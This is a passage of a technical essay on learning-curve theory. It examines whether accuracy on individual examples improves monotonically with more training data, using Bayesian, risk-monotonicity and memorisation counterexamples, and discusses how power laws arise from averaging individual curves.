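| Cells | Error at x = 0.5 | Largest error at any x | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

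With an odd number of cells, x = 0.5 lies at the middle of a cell, where the constant is exactly right, but with an even number it lies on a boundary, where the error is largest. The error at x = 0.5 therefore goes up and down, even though the largest and average errors fall at every step. *Deconstructing Distributions* remarks more generally that for each model there are versions that violate the properties the theorem does not cover.

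This counterexample uses a fixed grid, while pointwise accuracy is an average over seeds. If each seed shifted the grid by a random amount, the expected error at any point away from the ends would be 1/(4n), which falls steadily as n grows. But random shifts do not make the error fall steadily for every function. Suppose f is a sine wave between −1 and 1, and each cell's constant is the average of f over the cell. If cells are one wavelength wide, that average is zero wherever they start, so the error is zero at any point where the wave crosses zero. With cells half as wide, the expected squared error at the crossing rises to about 0.20, while the squared error averaged over all inputs falls from 0.50 to about 0.30.

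These bounds concern errors in a number, but the theorem concerns right and wrong answers, so getting from one to the other takes a further step. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when f(x) is at least one half, and the model applies the same rule to its approximation of f(x). The model then answers wrongly only if its numerical error is at least as large as the margin, which is the distance between f(x) and one half. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use this fact in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* to convert numerical errors into classification errors.

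If every example has a margin of at least m, the model answers all of them correctly once λ · √d · n^(−1/d) is below m. The pointwise law then holds easily, although n may have to be very large. With m = 0.1 and λ · √d = 1, the model needs more than 100 cells when d is 2 and more than 10 billion when d is 10.

Without a minimum margin, the law can fail. For example, if f(x) = x and the number of cells is odd, the model's constant on the middle cell is one half, so the model answers "yes" throughout that cell and is wrong just below x = 0.5. Some example therefore has an error of 1 whenever the number of cells is odd, however large it is. Audibert and Tsybakov's usual assumption is weaker than a minimum margin, because it only limits the share of examples with small margins. This is enough to control the average error but not the error on every example.

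### Bayesian inference with a correct prior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and uses data to update it to a posterior. For a fixed input x, let p_n(y) be the posterior probability of label y after n observations. The learner answers with the most probable label. If the prior is correct, meaning that labels and data really occur with the probabilities it assigns, the learner's answer is right with probability M_n = max_y p_n(y).

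Kaplun and colleagues prove that the expected value of M_n never falls. Let a_z be the probability, given the data so far, that the next observation is z, and let p_z be the posterior after it. Averaging the possible new posteriors gives back the old one, so p_n(y) = Σ a_z · p_z(y) for every label y. If y* is the label that is most probable now, then

M_n = Σ a_z · p_z(y*) ≤ Σ a_z · max_y p_z(y) = expected M_(n+1).

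The inequality holds because the largest probability in each new posterior is at least the probability of y* (the maximum is a convex function). The learner could always ignore the next observation and keep its answer, so changing the answer only when another label becomes more probable cannot hurt on average. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) connects results of this kind to the total evidence theorem, according to which a decision has the highest expected utility when it takes all observations into account.

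The same decomposition proves entropy monotonicity, which means that, on every example, the expected entropy of the model's probabilities never rises as n grows. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p · log p, is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally probable. Because entropy is concave, the average entropy of the possible new posteriors is at most the entropy of the old one.

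Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian method for predicting numbers. Its prior assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with a known covariance. The posterior variance, which measures uncertainty at a test input, depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, and adding a training input can never increase it. Kaplun and colleagues treat this variance as the difficulty of the test input, so for a given training set, all test inputs can be ranked by difficulty.

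The error for a particular function can increase even as the posterior variance falls. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the values at a training input and a test input have a correlation of 0.9. If the true values are 1 at the training input and 0 at the test input, observing the training value exactly moves the test prediction from 0, which was correct, to 0.9, while the variance at the test input falls from 1 to 0.19. This combination of values is unlikely under the prior but possible.

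### What the Bayesian proof leaves open

The Bayesian lemma averages over the possible labels of x, whereas accuracy monotonicity concerns an example z = (x, y) whose label is fixed. A small example, not from *Deconstructing Distributions*, shows that the difference matters. Label 1 has prior probability 0.6 and label 0 has prior probability 0.4. The learner then receives independent signals, each indicating the true label with probability 0.8.

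With no signals, the learner always answers 1. A single signal outweighs the prior, so the learner follows it. Two conflicting signals cancel, leaving only the prior, so with two signals the learner answers 0 only if both indicate 0. With three signals, it follows the majority. The table gives the resulting accuracy for each label and the average probability that the learner assigns to the correct label.

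| Signals | Accuracy if label is 1 | Accuracy if label is 0 | Average accuracy | Probability on correct label if it is 1 | Probability on correct label if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.740 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.862 | 0.793 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.896 | 0.844 |

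Average accuracy rises at every step, as the lemma guarantees, but each step lowers accuracy for one of the two labels. Accuracy monotonicity fails on both examples, (x, 1) and (x, 0), even though the prior is correct and the learner makes the best possible use of its data. The Bayesian part of Theorem 5.1 is therefore false if the label is fixed, as it is in the paper's definition.

The lemma guarantees improvement only on average over a group of examples that the learner cannot tell apart in advance. Suppose the learner starts with the same prior for 100 photographs, 60 of which have label 1. If it receives signals about each one, expected accuracy over the whole group rises at every step, although accuracy falls on the 60 at some steps and on the other 40 at others.

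A weaker guarantee still holds when the label is fixed, as the last two columns of the table illustrate. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, discuss a result that the expected posterior probability of the true state never falls when the data come from that state. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by a ratio: how probable the observation was under the true state, divided by how probable it was overall. Data from the true state tend to make the ratio greater than 1. So the learner's confidence in the right label grows on average even when its accuracy falls, which can happen because accuracy depends only on which label is most probable, and one signal can change that. Hart and Rinott also show that with three or more possible states, the expected probability of a particular false state can rise, and can even go up and down many times.

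Entropy monotonicity also fails once the label is fixed. If the prior probability of label 1 is 0.9 but the true label is 0, the learner starts out confident and wrong. One signal of 80% reliability raises its expected entropy from 0.33 to 0.52, because the signal usually indicates label 0, which should make the learner less certain.

Real training fixes much more than one label, and then even the guarantee about confidence can fail. Suppose there are three possible worlds, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A test example has label 1 in A and B and label 0 in C. The training data have one pattern in A and another in both B and C. Before seeing any data, the learner gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 and answers 1. If the true world is B, the data rule out A, the probability of label 1 falls to one third, and the learner switches from the right answer to the wrong one.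 Averaged over the three worlds, accuracy still rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But real training data come from only one world, so retraining with new seeds does not average over the others.

Loog and Viering give a similar example for loss. A learner estimates a fair coin's probability of heads, starting from a uniform prior. Before any tosses, it correctly gives heads a probability of one half. After one toss, it gives two thirds to whichever side came up, and its expected loss on the next toss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. With many more tosses, the loss falls back toward 0.69.

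### Wrong priors and real recipes

If the prior is wrong, even the guarantee about averages fails. In the signal example, if the learner assumes that 60% of labels are 1 when the true share is 90%, its accuracy for each label is the same as in the table, but the average gives more weight to label 1. Average accuracy after 0, 1, 2 and 3 signals is 0.9, 0.8, 0.928 and 0.896, so it falls after the first and third signals.

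More realistic models behave similarly. In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, Sollich studied learners whose assumptions differ from the process that generates the data. He found that when inputs have many dimensions, learning curves can have long plateaus and arbitrarily many peaks, where more data make the average error worse. According to Viering and Loog, Sollich later let the learner tune its assumed noise level and smoothness to the data, and the curve became monotone in the case that had produced arbitrarily many peaks. But tuning cannot correct every wrong assumption. Loog and Viering describe a regression problem in which roughly half the data points lie at one fixed location and have no noise, while the learner assumes equal noise everywhere. The average error has a broad peak even though the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly.

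Kaplun and colleagues trained the same image classifiers many times and found non-monotone examples, which conflicts with the theorem's account of learning. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. The mathematical models may be too simple to describe real training, or current training methods may be suboptimal, perhaps because they act like inference with a wrong prior. In the second case, non-monotone examples would become rarer as training methods improve. Kaplun and colleagues support this explanation by noting that weaker models do well on these examples, which must therefore be learnable.

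The signal example weakens this argument. With no signals, the learner is always right when the label is 1, but only because its default guess happens to be correct. A weak classifier may get a photograph right for the same reason, and its accuracy on that photograph may later fall because it has learned something true about similar ones. So a fall in accuracy on a single example does not by itself show that a training method is suboptimal.

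Confident mistakes would be better evidence that the prior is wrong. If the prior is correct, answers to which the learner assigns a probability of 0.95 are wrong only one time in twenty on average, whatever it answered before. If extra training often replaced right answers with wrong ones held that confidently, across many unrelated tasks, a wrong prior would be the likely cause. Drops in accuracy on examples where two labels are almost tied would be much weaker evidence, because even an ideal learner changes its answers on those.

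## What can be proved about average error, and why it does not carry over to each example

A Bayesian learner with a correct prior improves on average with every observation, but ordinary training has no such guarantee. With some standard learning algorithms, more data can increase even the average error. Theorists have found ways to prevent this, but their guarantees cover only the average. A learner can still get worse on some examples because it generalises.

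### More data, higher average error

Loog and colleagues call a learner risk monotonic if its expected loss on a fresh example never rises when the training set grows by one:

E[R(A(S_(n+1)))] ≤ E[R(A(S_n))] for every n.

Here S_n is a random training set of size n, A(S_n) is the model the learner produces from it, R is that model's risk, and the expectation is over training sets. In the strongest version, the inequality must hold for every data distribution. Most of the researchers and practitioners they talked to assumed that more data improves performance in this sense.

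The assumption fails even for empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. One of Loog and colleagues' cases has only two possible examples. Example a has input 1, example b has input 0.1, and the correct output is 1 for both. The model predicts h · x, where h is the only parameter, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the correct output. Setting h = 1 gives a loss of 0 on a and 0.9 on b, while h = 10 gives a loss of 9 on a and 0 on b. Since a makes up 10% of the data, h = 1 has the lower average loss, 0.81 against 0.9.

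One a carries as much weight as ten b's, so the learner chooses h = 1 if at least one in eleven training examples is an a. It breaks ties by choosing the smaller h. A single a is enough with 11 training examples, but two are needed with 12, so the chance of choosing h = 1 drops from 69% to 34%.

| Training examples | Expected loss on a | Expected loss on b | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.10 | 0.09 | 0.891 |
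| 11 | 2.82 | 0.62 | 0.838 |
| 12 | 5.93 | 0.31 | 0.869 |
| 22 | 3.05 | 0.59 | 0.841 |
| 23 | 5.33 | 0.37 | 0.863 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.810 |

The average rises again after every multiple of 11, so no training set is large enough to end the increases, although they shrink. Loog and colleagues proved a more general result for linear models without an intercept, trained on any of three standard losses. For every n, there is a data distribution on which one more training example raises the average loss. Adding a small penalty on large parameters, a common remedy for unstable fits, doesn't always help, and in one of their cases it made a steadily falling curve rise in places.

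The table also shows that the average loss can be a poor guide to the loss on single examples. From the first row to the last, the average falls by 9%, while the loss on b, which is 90% of the data, rises tenfold.

Researchers knew of two other ways for average error to rise with more data. In peaking, now better known as double descent, the error rises to a peak where the number of training examples is about equal to the number of parameters, and then falls again. Near the peak, a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including the noise, and small amounts of noise can produce very large parameter values. In dipping, the error reaches its minimum at some finite n, then rises and never returns to that minimum. This happens when the learner cannot represent the best classifier and trains on a different loss from the one used to test it. Neither explains the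 case above, which has one parameter and uses the same loss for training and testing.

These results are consistent with the many theorems in which error bounds shrink as data increase, because the error can go up and down beneath a falling bound. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) argues that empirical risk minimisation is monotone whenever the learner chooses from a finite set of models, but it proves only that an upper bound on the error falls. Two models are enough for a counterexample. Suppose 60% of labels are 1, and the learner must either always answer 1 or always answer 0. It picks whichever fits its training data better, and picks 1 in a tie. With two training examples, it picks 0 only if both have label 0, so its average error is 43.2%. With three, it picks 0 if at least two have label 0, and the average error rises to 47.0%.

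### Making any learner monotone

A learner that ignores its data is risk monotonic, so the property is interesting only if the learner also learns from its data. In a 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no risk monotonic classifier is consistent. A classifier is consistent if, for every data distribution, its error approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. Pestov disproved the conjecture in 2021 for problems with two labels, as Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) recount in *Monotone Learning*. His learner divides the inputs into cells and predicts the majority label in each. It reconsiders the division only at exponentially growing training set sizes, and splits a cell only under strict conditions.

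Other researchers looked for a wrapper, a procedure that makes any existing learner monotone. The simplest one keeps the old model unless the new one does better on held-out data. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) tested this wrapper and a stricter version that switches only if a statistical test finds the new model significantly better. If the test has a false alarm rate of α, the error never rises over n rounds with probability at least (1 − α)^n. This guarantee is weak for long runs, because the bound is only 13% when α = 0.05 and n = 40. In practice the stricter version did much better, and fewer than 1% of its decisions on a standard set of handwritten digits increased the error.

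*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) replaced the test with a margin. Its wrapper accepts a new model only if the model's average loss on the data is lower than the current model's by more than sampling error could explain. With high probability, the risk never rises once n passes a modest threshold. Mhammedi first claimed that the expected risk never rises either, but Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem allows the expected risk to rise by up to 1/n^b at each step, where the user chooses b.

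Any comparison based on finite data is sometimes wrong, so the wrapper can still switch to a worse model. If the old model has an error of 20%, the new one has 25%, and the wrapper switches by mistake one time in ten, the expected error rises to 20.5%. Bousquet and colleagues solved this with a wrapper that deliberately makes the models slightly worse by replacing some of their answers with random labels. It replaces fewer answers as data accumulate, and the resulting improvement offsets the increase in error from occasional bad switches.

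For example, suppose there are two labels and the wrapper randomises 10% of answers at one stage and 5% at the next. The old model's error is 23% at the first stage and would be 21.5% at the second, while the worse new model's would be 26.25%. The wrapper can choose the worse model up to 31% of the time without raising the expected error. Random labels would lower the error of a model that is wrong more than half the time, so the wrapper first compares the model with its exact opposite on the data and keeps the better one. Problems with more labels need a similar step.

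This makes every classifier with a finite number of labels risk monotonic for every data distribution, but the wrapped learner may have higher error than the original. With n training examples, the theorem guarantees only that it does about as well as the original did at some size between n/30 and n, apart from a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In the worst case, n/30, the reducible error would nearly triple at the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification. The result matters mainly because it shows that rising average error is avoidable in principle.

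A wrapper that keeps average loss from rising can still make single examples worse, even if it uses every model's exact average loss. In the case of a and b, it would switch from h = 10 to h = 1 at the first opportunity and never switch back, raising the expected loss on b from 0.09 to 0.9. In classification, it would accept a model that corrects 14 errors in 100 examples but introduces 4 new ones. A wrapper that rejected every model with new errors would reject most useful updates, and it could only check the examples in its held-out data.

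The guarantee holds for every data distribution, but this does not extend it to individual examples, because changing the distribution changes both the training data and the test data. The word "pointwise" can be confusing. In some papers on learning rates, it means that a bound's constants may depend on the data distribution, as they do in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. The "point" is a distribution, and the error is still an average over examples drawn from it.

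### A guarantee without a wrapper

Some classical methods are risk monotonic without modification. If a learner predicts a number using the average of its n observations, its expected squared error on a test value z is (z − μ)² + σ²/n, where μ and σ² are the true mean and variance. This error falls as n grows for every z, so in this case the guarantee also holds for each example.

Estimating a variance is harder. Suppose the learner knows that the mean is 0 and estimates the variance by the average of the squared observations. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observations most probable under a normal distribution. Loog and colleagues proved that if the data can have any distribution, no training set size is large enough to make this method risk monotonic from then on. Whether it is risk monotonic when the data really are normal remained open until Sellke and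 Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that it is. They measured the expected log loss on a new observation, minus the loss that the true distribution would have. For n > 2 this excess is

E_n = ½ · [ψ(n/2) − log(n/2) + n/(n − 2) − 1],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The excess is 0.816 with three observations, 0.365 with four and 0.227 with five, whatever the true variance. With one or two observations it is infinite.

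Sellke and Yin also proved a stronger property, complete monotonicity, which means that all successive derivatives of the formula alternate in sign. The first derivative is negative and the second is positive, so each observation helps, but less than the one before. Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the proofs. The researchers asked an unreleased version about the one-dimensional problem, and it returned a proof for any number of dimensions. The public version later proved the same theorem on its first attempt. The researchers contributed by asking for extensions, checking the proofs and editing the text.

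Even complete monotonicity describes only the average over new observations. If the true variance is 1, the expected loss on one particular value z is

½ · log(2π) + ½ · [ψ(n/2) − log(n/2)] + (z²/2) · n/(n − 2).

The last term falls as n grows, but the middle term rises. At z = 0 the last term is zero, so every additional observation increases the loss there, even though values near 0 are the most common.

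| Observations | Average excess loss | Loss at z = 0 | Loss at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.734 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.784 | 4.78 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.812 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.867 | 3.37 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.919 | 2.92 |

With few observations, the learner often underestimates the variance and puts too much probability near 0. More data correct this, which raises the loss on values near 0. Once n is large, each further observation raises the expected loss on every value within about 0.71 standard deviations of the mean, a range that contains 52% of test values. So a learner can be completely monotone on average while each further observation makes its expected loss slightly worse on more than half of its test examples.

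### Memorising and generalising

One simple learner does improve on every example. It memorises its training data, returns the stored label for any input it has seen, and guesses at random otherwise. If labels contain no errors, an example that turns up with probability p in each training draw, and that the learner would guess correctly with probability g, has a pointwise accuracy of

Acc_z(n) = 1 − (1 − g) · (1 − p)^n.

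This never falls, and its average over examples can even follow a power law. But the learner knows nothing about inputs it has not seen. (With noisy labels the guarantee fails, because a wrong label in the training data can replace a lucky guess.)

A learner generalises by letting data about other inputs influence its answer, which creates a risk of setbacks. If an input x never occurs in training and has two possible labels, any change in how often the learner gives each answer lowers its accuracy for one of those labels. A learner that could never get worse on x, whichever label is correct, would therefore have to learn nothing about x from other inputs. A learner that generalises avoids setbacks on unseen inputs only where the other data keep supporting the correct answer.

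For an exception to a rule, the other examples suggest the wrong answer. Suppose a learner must say which birds fly, and there are 20 equally common species, all of which fly except penguins. A memoriser remembers the species it has seen and tosses a coin for any other. A second learner also remembers the species it has seen, but for a new species it gives whichever answer has been more common so far, and tosses a coin only if there is a tie.

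| Observations | Memoriser, any species | Generaliser, penguins | Generaliser, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 14 | 75.6% | 51.2% | 97.6% |
| 45 | 95.0% | 90.1% | 99.5% |

After one observation, the generaliser almost certainly predicts that birds fly. Its average accuracy rises to 90.5%, but it is right about penguins only if the one bird it observed was a penguin. It needs 14 observations to regain its initial accuracy on penguins.

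The learner can avoid this setback only by generalising more slowly. To keep its accuracy on penguins from ever falling below 50%, it could answer "flies" for an unseen species at most 53% of the time after the first observation, and could not apply the rule fully until the fourteenth. The delay grows as exceptions get rarer, reaching about 700,000 observations for one that makes up a millionth of the data. No sensible training recipe would delay that long, so some non-monotone examples seem to be a normal consequence of learning rules quickly. How many there are in practice depends on how often real data contain such exceptions, which cannot be determined from this argument.

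Children learning English have a similar setback when they say "comed", often after a period of using the correct form. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) studied such errors in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, analysing 11,521 irregular past tense forms in the speech of 83 children. This setback is more serious than the one with penguins, where the learner loses only a lucky guess and never forgets a species it has seen. Said (2023), in *Double descent in human learning*, points out that such setbacks usually affect only some tasks, whereas double descent affects overall performance.

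### Whether unlearning is ever necessary

Psychologists call it U-shaped learning when a learner's behaviour goes from correct to incorrect and back to correct. Baliga, Case and colleagues (2006), in *When Unlearning Helps*, asked whether some things cannot be learned without it. They used Gold's mathematical model of language learning, in which a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives the sentences of one language in any order, possibly with repetitions, and is never told which sentences are not in the language. After each sentence, it proposes a grammar. A U-shape occurs when the learner proposes a correct grammar, abandons it for an incorrect one, and later returns to a correct one.

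Whether a learner needs U-shapes depends on what counts as success. If the learner must eventually settle on one correct grammar, any class of languages that can be learned can be learned without U-shapes. Some classes do require U-shapes if the learner may switch forever among different grammars for the correct language. Baliga and colleagues also considered learners that never return to any abandoned hypothesis, right or wrong. This stricter rule prevents learners from learning some classes that they could otherwise learn by settling on one grammar.

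Carlucci and Case, in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, explain how one can prove that U-shaped learning is necessary. Suppose that after a few sentences the learner guesses a large language containing them, but must also be able to learn the small language consisting of those sentences alone. If it keeps hearing only those sentences, it must at some point switch to the small language. Unlike the children, then, this learner starts with the general rule and moves to the list. If new sentences from the large language then arrive, it must return to its first guess, which it had to abandon even though it was correct.

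Whether a learner needs U-shapes also depends on its memory. Case and Moelius (2008), in *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning*, showed that U-shapes are unnecessary for learners that remember only their latest grammar. But Carlucci and Case report that a learner with three memory states can learn some classes that no learner with finitely many states can learn without U-shapes.

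These theorems are about whole grammars. Every U-shape involves a setback on at least one sentence, because the incorrect grammar must misclassify some sentence that the correct grammars before and after it classify correctly. But a learner with no U-shapes can still get worse on single sentences repeatedly, because its classification of a sentence can change back and forth before it finds its first correct grammar. The necessity results also don't show that pointwise accuracy must fall, since they require a U-shape only for some order of the sentences, while pointwise accuracy is an average over the random orders that occur in training.

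## How very different individual curves produce one smooth power law

Even when average error follows a perfect power law, the errors on single examples can follow curves of quite different shapes. For example, an average error of (1 + n)^(−1/2) starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 at n = 3, 0.1 at n = 99 and 0.01 at n = 9,999. The table compares three recipes with exactly this average.

| | Shared power law | Exponentials | Steps |
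|---|---|---|---|
| Error on one example | (1 + n)^(−1/2) | e^(−rn), where r depends on the example | 1 until n = T, then 0, where T depends on the example |
| Average error at n = 99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Examples with error above one half at n = 99 | none | 9.4% | 10% |
| Examples with error below 1% at n = 99 | none | 76% | 90% |
| Average error at n = 399 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Increasing n from 99 to 399 halves the average error in every column. Under the shared power law, the recipe becomes more reliable on every example. Under steps, 90% of examples were already solved and stay solved, 5% go from always wrong to always right, and the remaining 5% stay always wrong.

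Accuracy monotonicity holds in all three columns, although a smooth average does not guarantee it. But if there are infinitely many examples, the pointwise scaling law holds only for the shared power law, with C = 1 and α = 0.5. With exponentials, the average error at n = 1,000,000 is 0.001, but an example with a rate of 0.0000001 still has an error of 0.9. Some examples are slow enough to break any proposed bound, however large n gets. With steps, some examples still have an error of 1.

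### Exponential curves with a spread of rates

The exponential column needs a particular spread of rates. Suppose the rates follow a Gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with density

b^a · r^(a−1) · e^(−br) / Γ(a).

Here a and b are positive constants, and Γ(a) is the number that makes the total probability 1. The average error is the integral of e^(−rn) times this density. Multiplying the two exponentials gives e^(−(b+n)r), so the integrand has the same form as before, with b + n in place of b in the exponent. The integral of r^(a−1) · e^(−(b+n)r) is Γ(a)/(b + n)^a, and therefore

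average error = b^a / (b + n)^a = (1 + n/b)^(−a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, this is the average in the table. An example with a rate of 1 has an error of 5% at n = 3 and about 10^(−43) at n = 99, where the average error is still 0.1.

In this recipe, the error on each example shrinks by its own constant proportion per unit of n. The average error shrinks more and more slowly because the fast examples soon contribute almost nothing to it. The mean rate, weighted by the error left on each example, is a/(b + n), which falls from 0.5 at n = 0 to 0.005 at n = 99.

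Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, give this derivation for students who learn at different speeds. They also point out that no other distribution of rates gives exactly the same average. In practice, the average curve hardly narrows down the distribution of rates, because other distributions come very close. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error at n = 100 is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for a Gamma distribution with a = b = 1.

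At large n, the average depends on how many examples have rates close to zero. If the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, the average would look roughly like a power law for a while, but by n = 1,000 it would be about 5 · 10^(−8) instead of 0.001. So if the individual curves are exponential, a power law that lasts over many orders of magnitude requires some examples that the recipe learns extremely slowly.

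The shared power law requires the examples to have nearly the same exponent, though the constants in front may differ. According to *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023), averaging power functions with varying exponents tends to give a power of the logarithm of n, which falls much more slowly than a power of n. If the error on each example were (1 + n)^(−r), with r following the Gamma distribution above, the average error would be 0.42 at n = 99 and still 0.31 at n = 9,999.

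### Steps, and the spread of learning times

For steps, the calculation is simpler. At any n, the error is 1 on the examples that the recipe has not yet learned and 0 on the rest, so

average error at n = share of examples with T > n.

The average error at n is the fraction of examples not yet learned by then, so the shape of the curve depends only on when each example is learned. To get (1 + n)^(−1/2), the recipe must learn half of the examples by n = 3, 90% by n = 99 and 99% by n = 9,999. Other learning times would give a straight line, a staircase or any other falling curve. The quantisation model, a theory that neural networks acquire discrete skills one after another, has this structure. Only measurements on single tokens can show whether language models have it too.

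Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, describe the same effect in human memory. They assume that a person can recall an item only while its memory strength is above a threshold. If the initial strengths follow a normal distribution and all decline at the same steady pace, the percentage recalled drops quickly while the peak of the distribution is crossing the threshold and slowly while a tail is crossing it.

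Telling the three recipes apart requires accuracies on individual examples. Measurements at n = 99 alone would identify the shared power law, because every example would have an accuracy of 0.9. Exponentials and steps look much more alike at a single n, since both leave most examples solved and a few with almost no improvement. Separating those two would require measuring the same examples at several values of n to see how wide a range of n each one's accuracy takes to rise.

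### The dispute over practice curves

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. People get faster and more accurate with practice, and curves averaged over many people usually fit a power function, which many researchers took to be a law of learning. William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average curve need not have the shape of any member's curve. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort examined 40 data sets covering 475 people. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that they found an exponential described learning better in more than 80% of individual cases, but that averaging produced a bias towards the power function. The paper found the same bias in its own data on forgetting. The power function had a 31% larger error than the exponential when each person was fitted separately, but the difference was negligible when one curve was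 fitted to all 921 data points.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) accepts that the power law was an artifact of averaging, but argues for a delayed exponential, in which improvement can start slowly and then speed up. The dispute is not completely settled, since some analyses of individuals' forgetting still favour a power function. One person's curve can also be an average. Murre and Chessa note that a single student could show a power law over a vocabulary list because some words are easier to learn than others, and that the same argument could apply to the features that make up each word.

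Something similar applies to machine learning, because pointwise accuracy is itself an average over seeds. If every training run learns an example in one step, but at a different time, the pointwise accuracy rises gradually.

### A memorising learner and rare examples

The memorising learner also shows how steps, exponentials and a power law can occur together. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model of learning whose average error could follow a power law with any exponent. His learner memorises the examples it sees and does not guess on new ones, which count as errors. There are infinitely many possible examples, all correctly labelled, and each draw produces example i with probability p_i.

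The learner fails on example i after n draws only if none of them was example i, which has probability (1 − p_i)^n. In a test, example i comes up with probability p_i, so

average error = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n.

In a single run, the learner learns each example in one step, when that example first appears. Another seed draws the data in a different order, so the step comes at a different time. The training recipe's error on example i, averaged over seeds, is (1 − p_i)^n, which falls exponentially.

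The shape of the average depends on the frequencies. If m examples are equally common and no others occur, the average is also exponential, roughly e^(−n/m). But many kinds of data follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+s)) for some constant s. Word frequencies in ordinary text are the usual example, with s close to 0.

After n draws, the learner has almost certainly seen the examples with frequencies far above 1/n, and almost certainly not those with frequencies far below it. The rank at which the frequency equals 1/n grows in proportion to n^(1/(1+s)). The total frequency of all examples beyond rank i shrinks in proportion to i^(−s). Combining the two, the average error is proportional to

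n^(−s/(1+s)).

For s = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and Hutter calculates that the average error is about 0.886/√n. For s = 0.1 the exponent is 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models as the amount of data grows. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because s can be chosen to fit any exponent below 1.

The next table shows the errors for the frequencies p_i = 1/(i(i + 1)), which add up to 1 and behave like s = 1.

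| Rank | Frequency | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 10,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 0.40 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100 | 1/10,100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 0.088 | 0.0089 | 0.00089 |

The error falls in every row, so accuracy is monotone on every example, and the average follows a power law almost exactly. But the pointwise scaling law fails because, at any n, examples much rarer than 1/n still have an error close to 1. No single C and α can therefore cover all examples, although separate constants for each example could.

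At n = 1,000,000 the average error is below 0.1%, but the learner would be wrong about 99% of the time or more for a user who mostly needs examples beyond rank 10,000.

To test this on real data, Hutter took the word frequencies in the first 20,469 words of a book and calculated the learner's error on any task of classifying words. A power law fitted reasonably well at moderate n. At larger n the error fell faster than the fitted curve, because the book has a finite number of different words and the exponential terms for the rarest ones eventually make up most of the error. The same must happen on any finite set of examples that a recipe learns exponentially, although it may take far more training than anyone will ever do.

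Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reaches the same formula by studying human and industrial learning, where the "examples" are situations that a worker or an organisation meets. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and much less on how the learner works. Uniform frequencies give an exponential curve, and power-law frequencies give a power law.

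His framework also contains a different route to a power law. Suppose all situations are equally common, but the chance of mastering a new one falls as a power of the share not yet mastered. Then the average is again a power law, and every situation follows the same curve. The power law then comes from the learner rather than the environment, so the average alone is not enough to tell which is the cause. Novikov acknowledges this, warning that three distinct mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape.

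He also considers forgetting. Suppose that each time a situation comes up, the learner masters it with probability 0.9 if it was unmastered, and loses it with probability 0.1 if it was mastered. The probability of having mastered any given situation then rises towards 0.9 and never falls, but each run keeps losing and regaining situations. Two snapshots of one run, taken late and far apart, would show about 9% of situations going from right to wrong, although accuracy monotonicity holds throughout.

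Neither model includes generalisation, which is the most serious objection to applying them to neural networks. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but he believes it captures a true reason for scaling laws in data. His learner must encounter each example separately, so the examples' frequencies alone determine when it learns each one.

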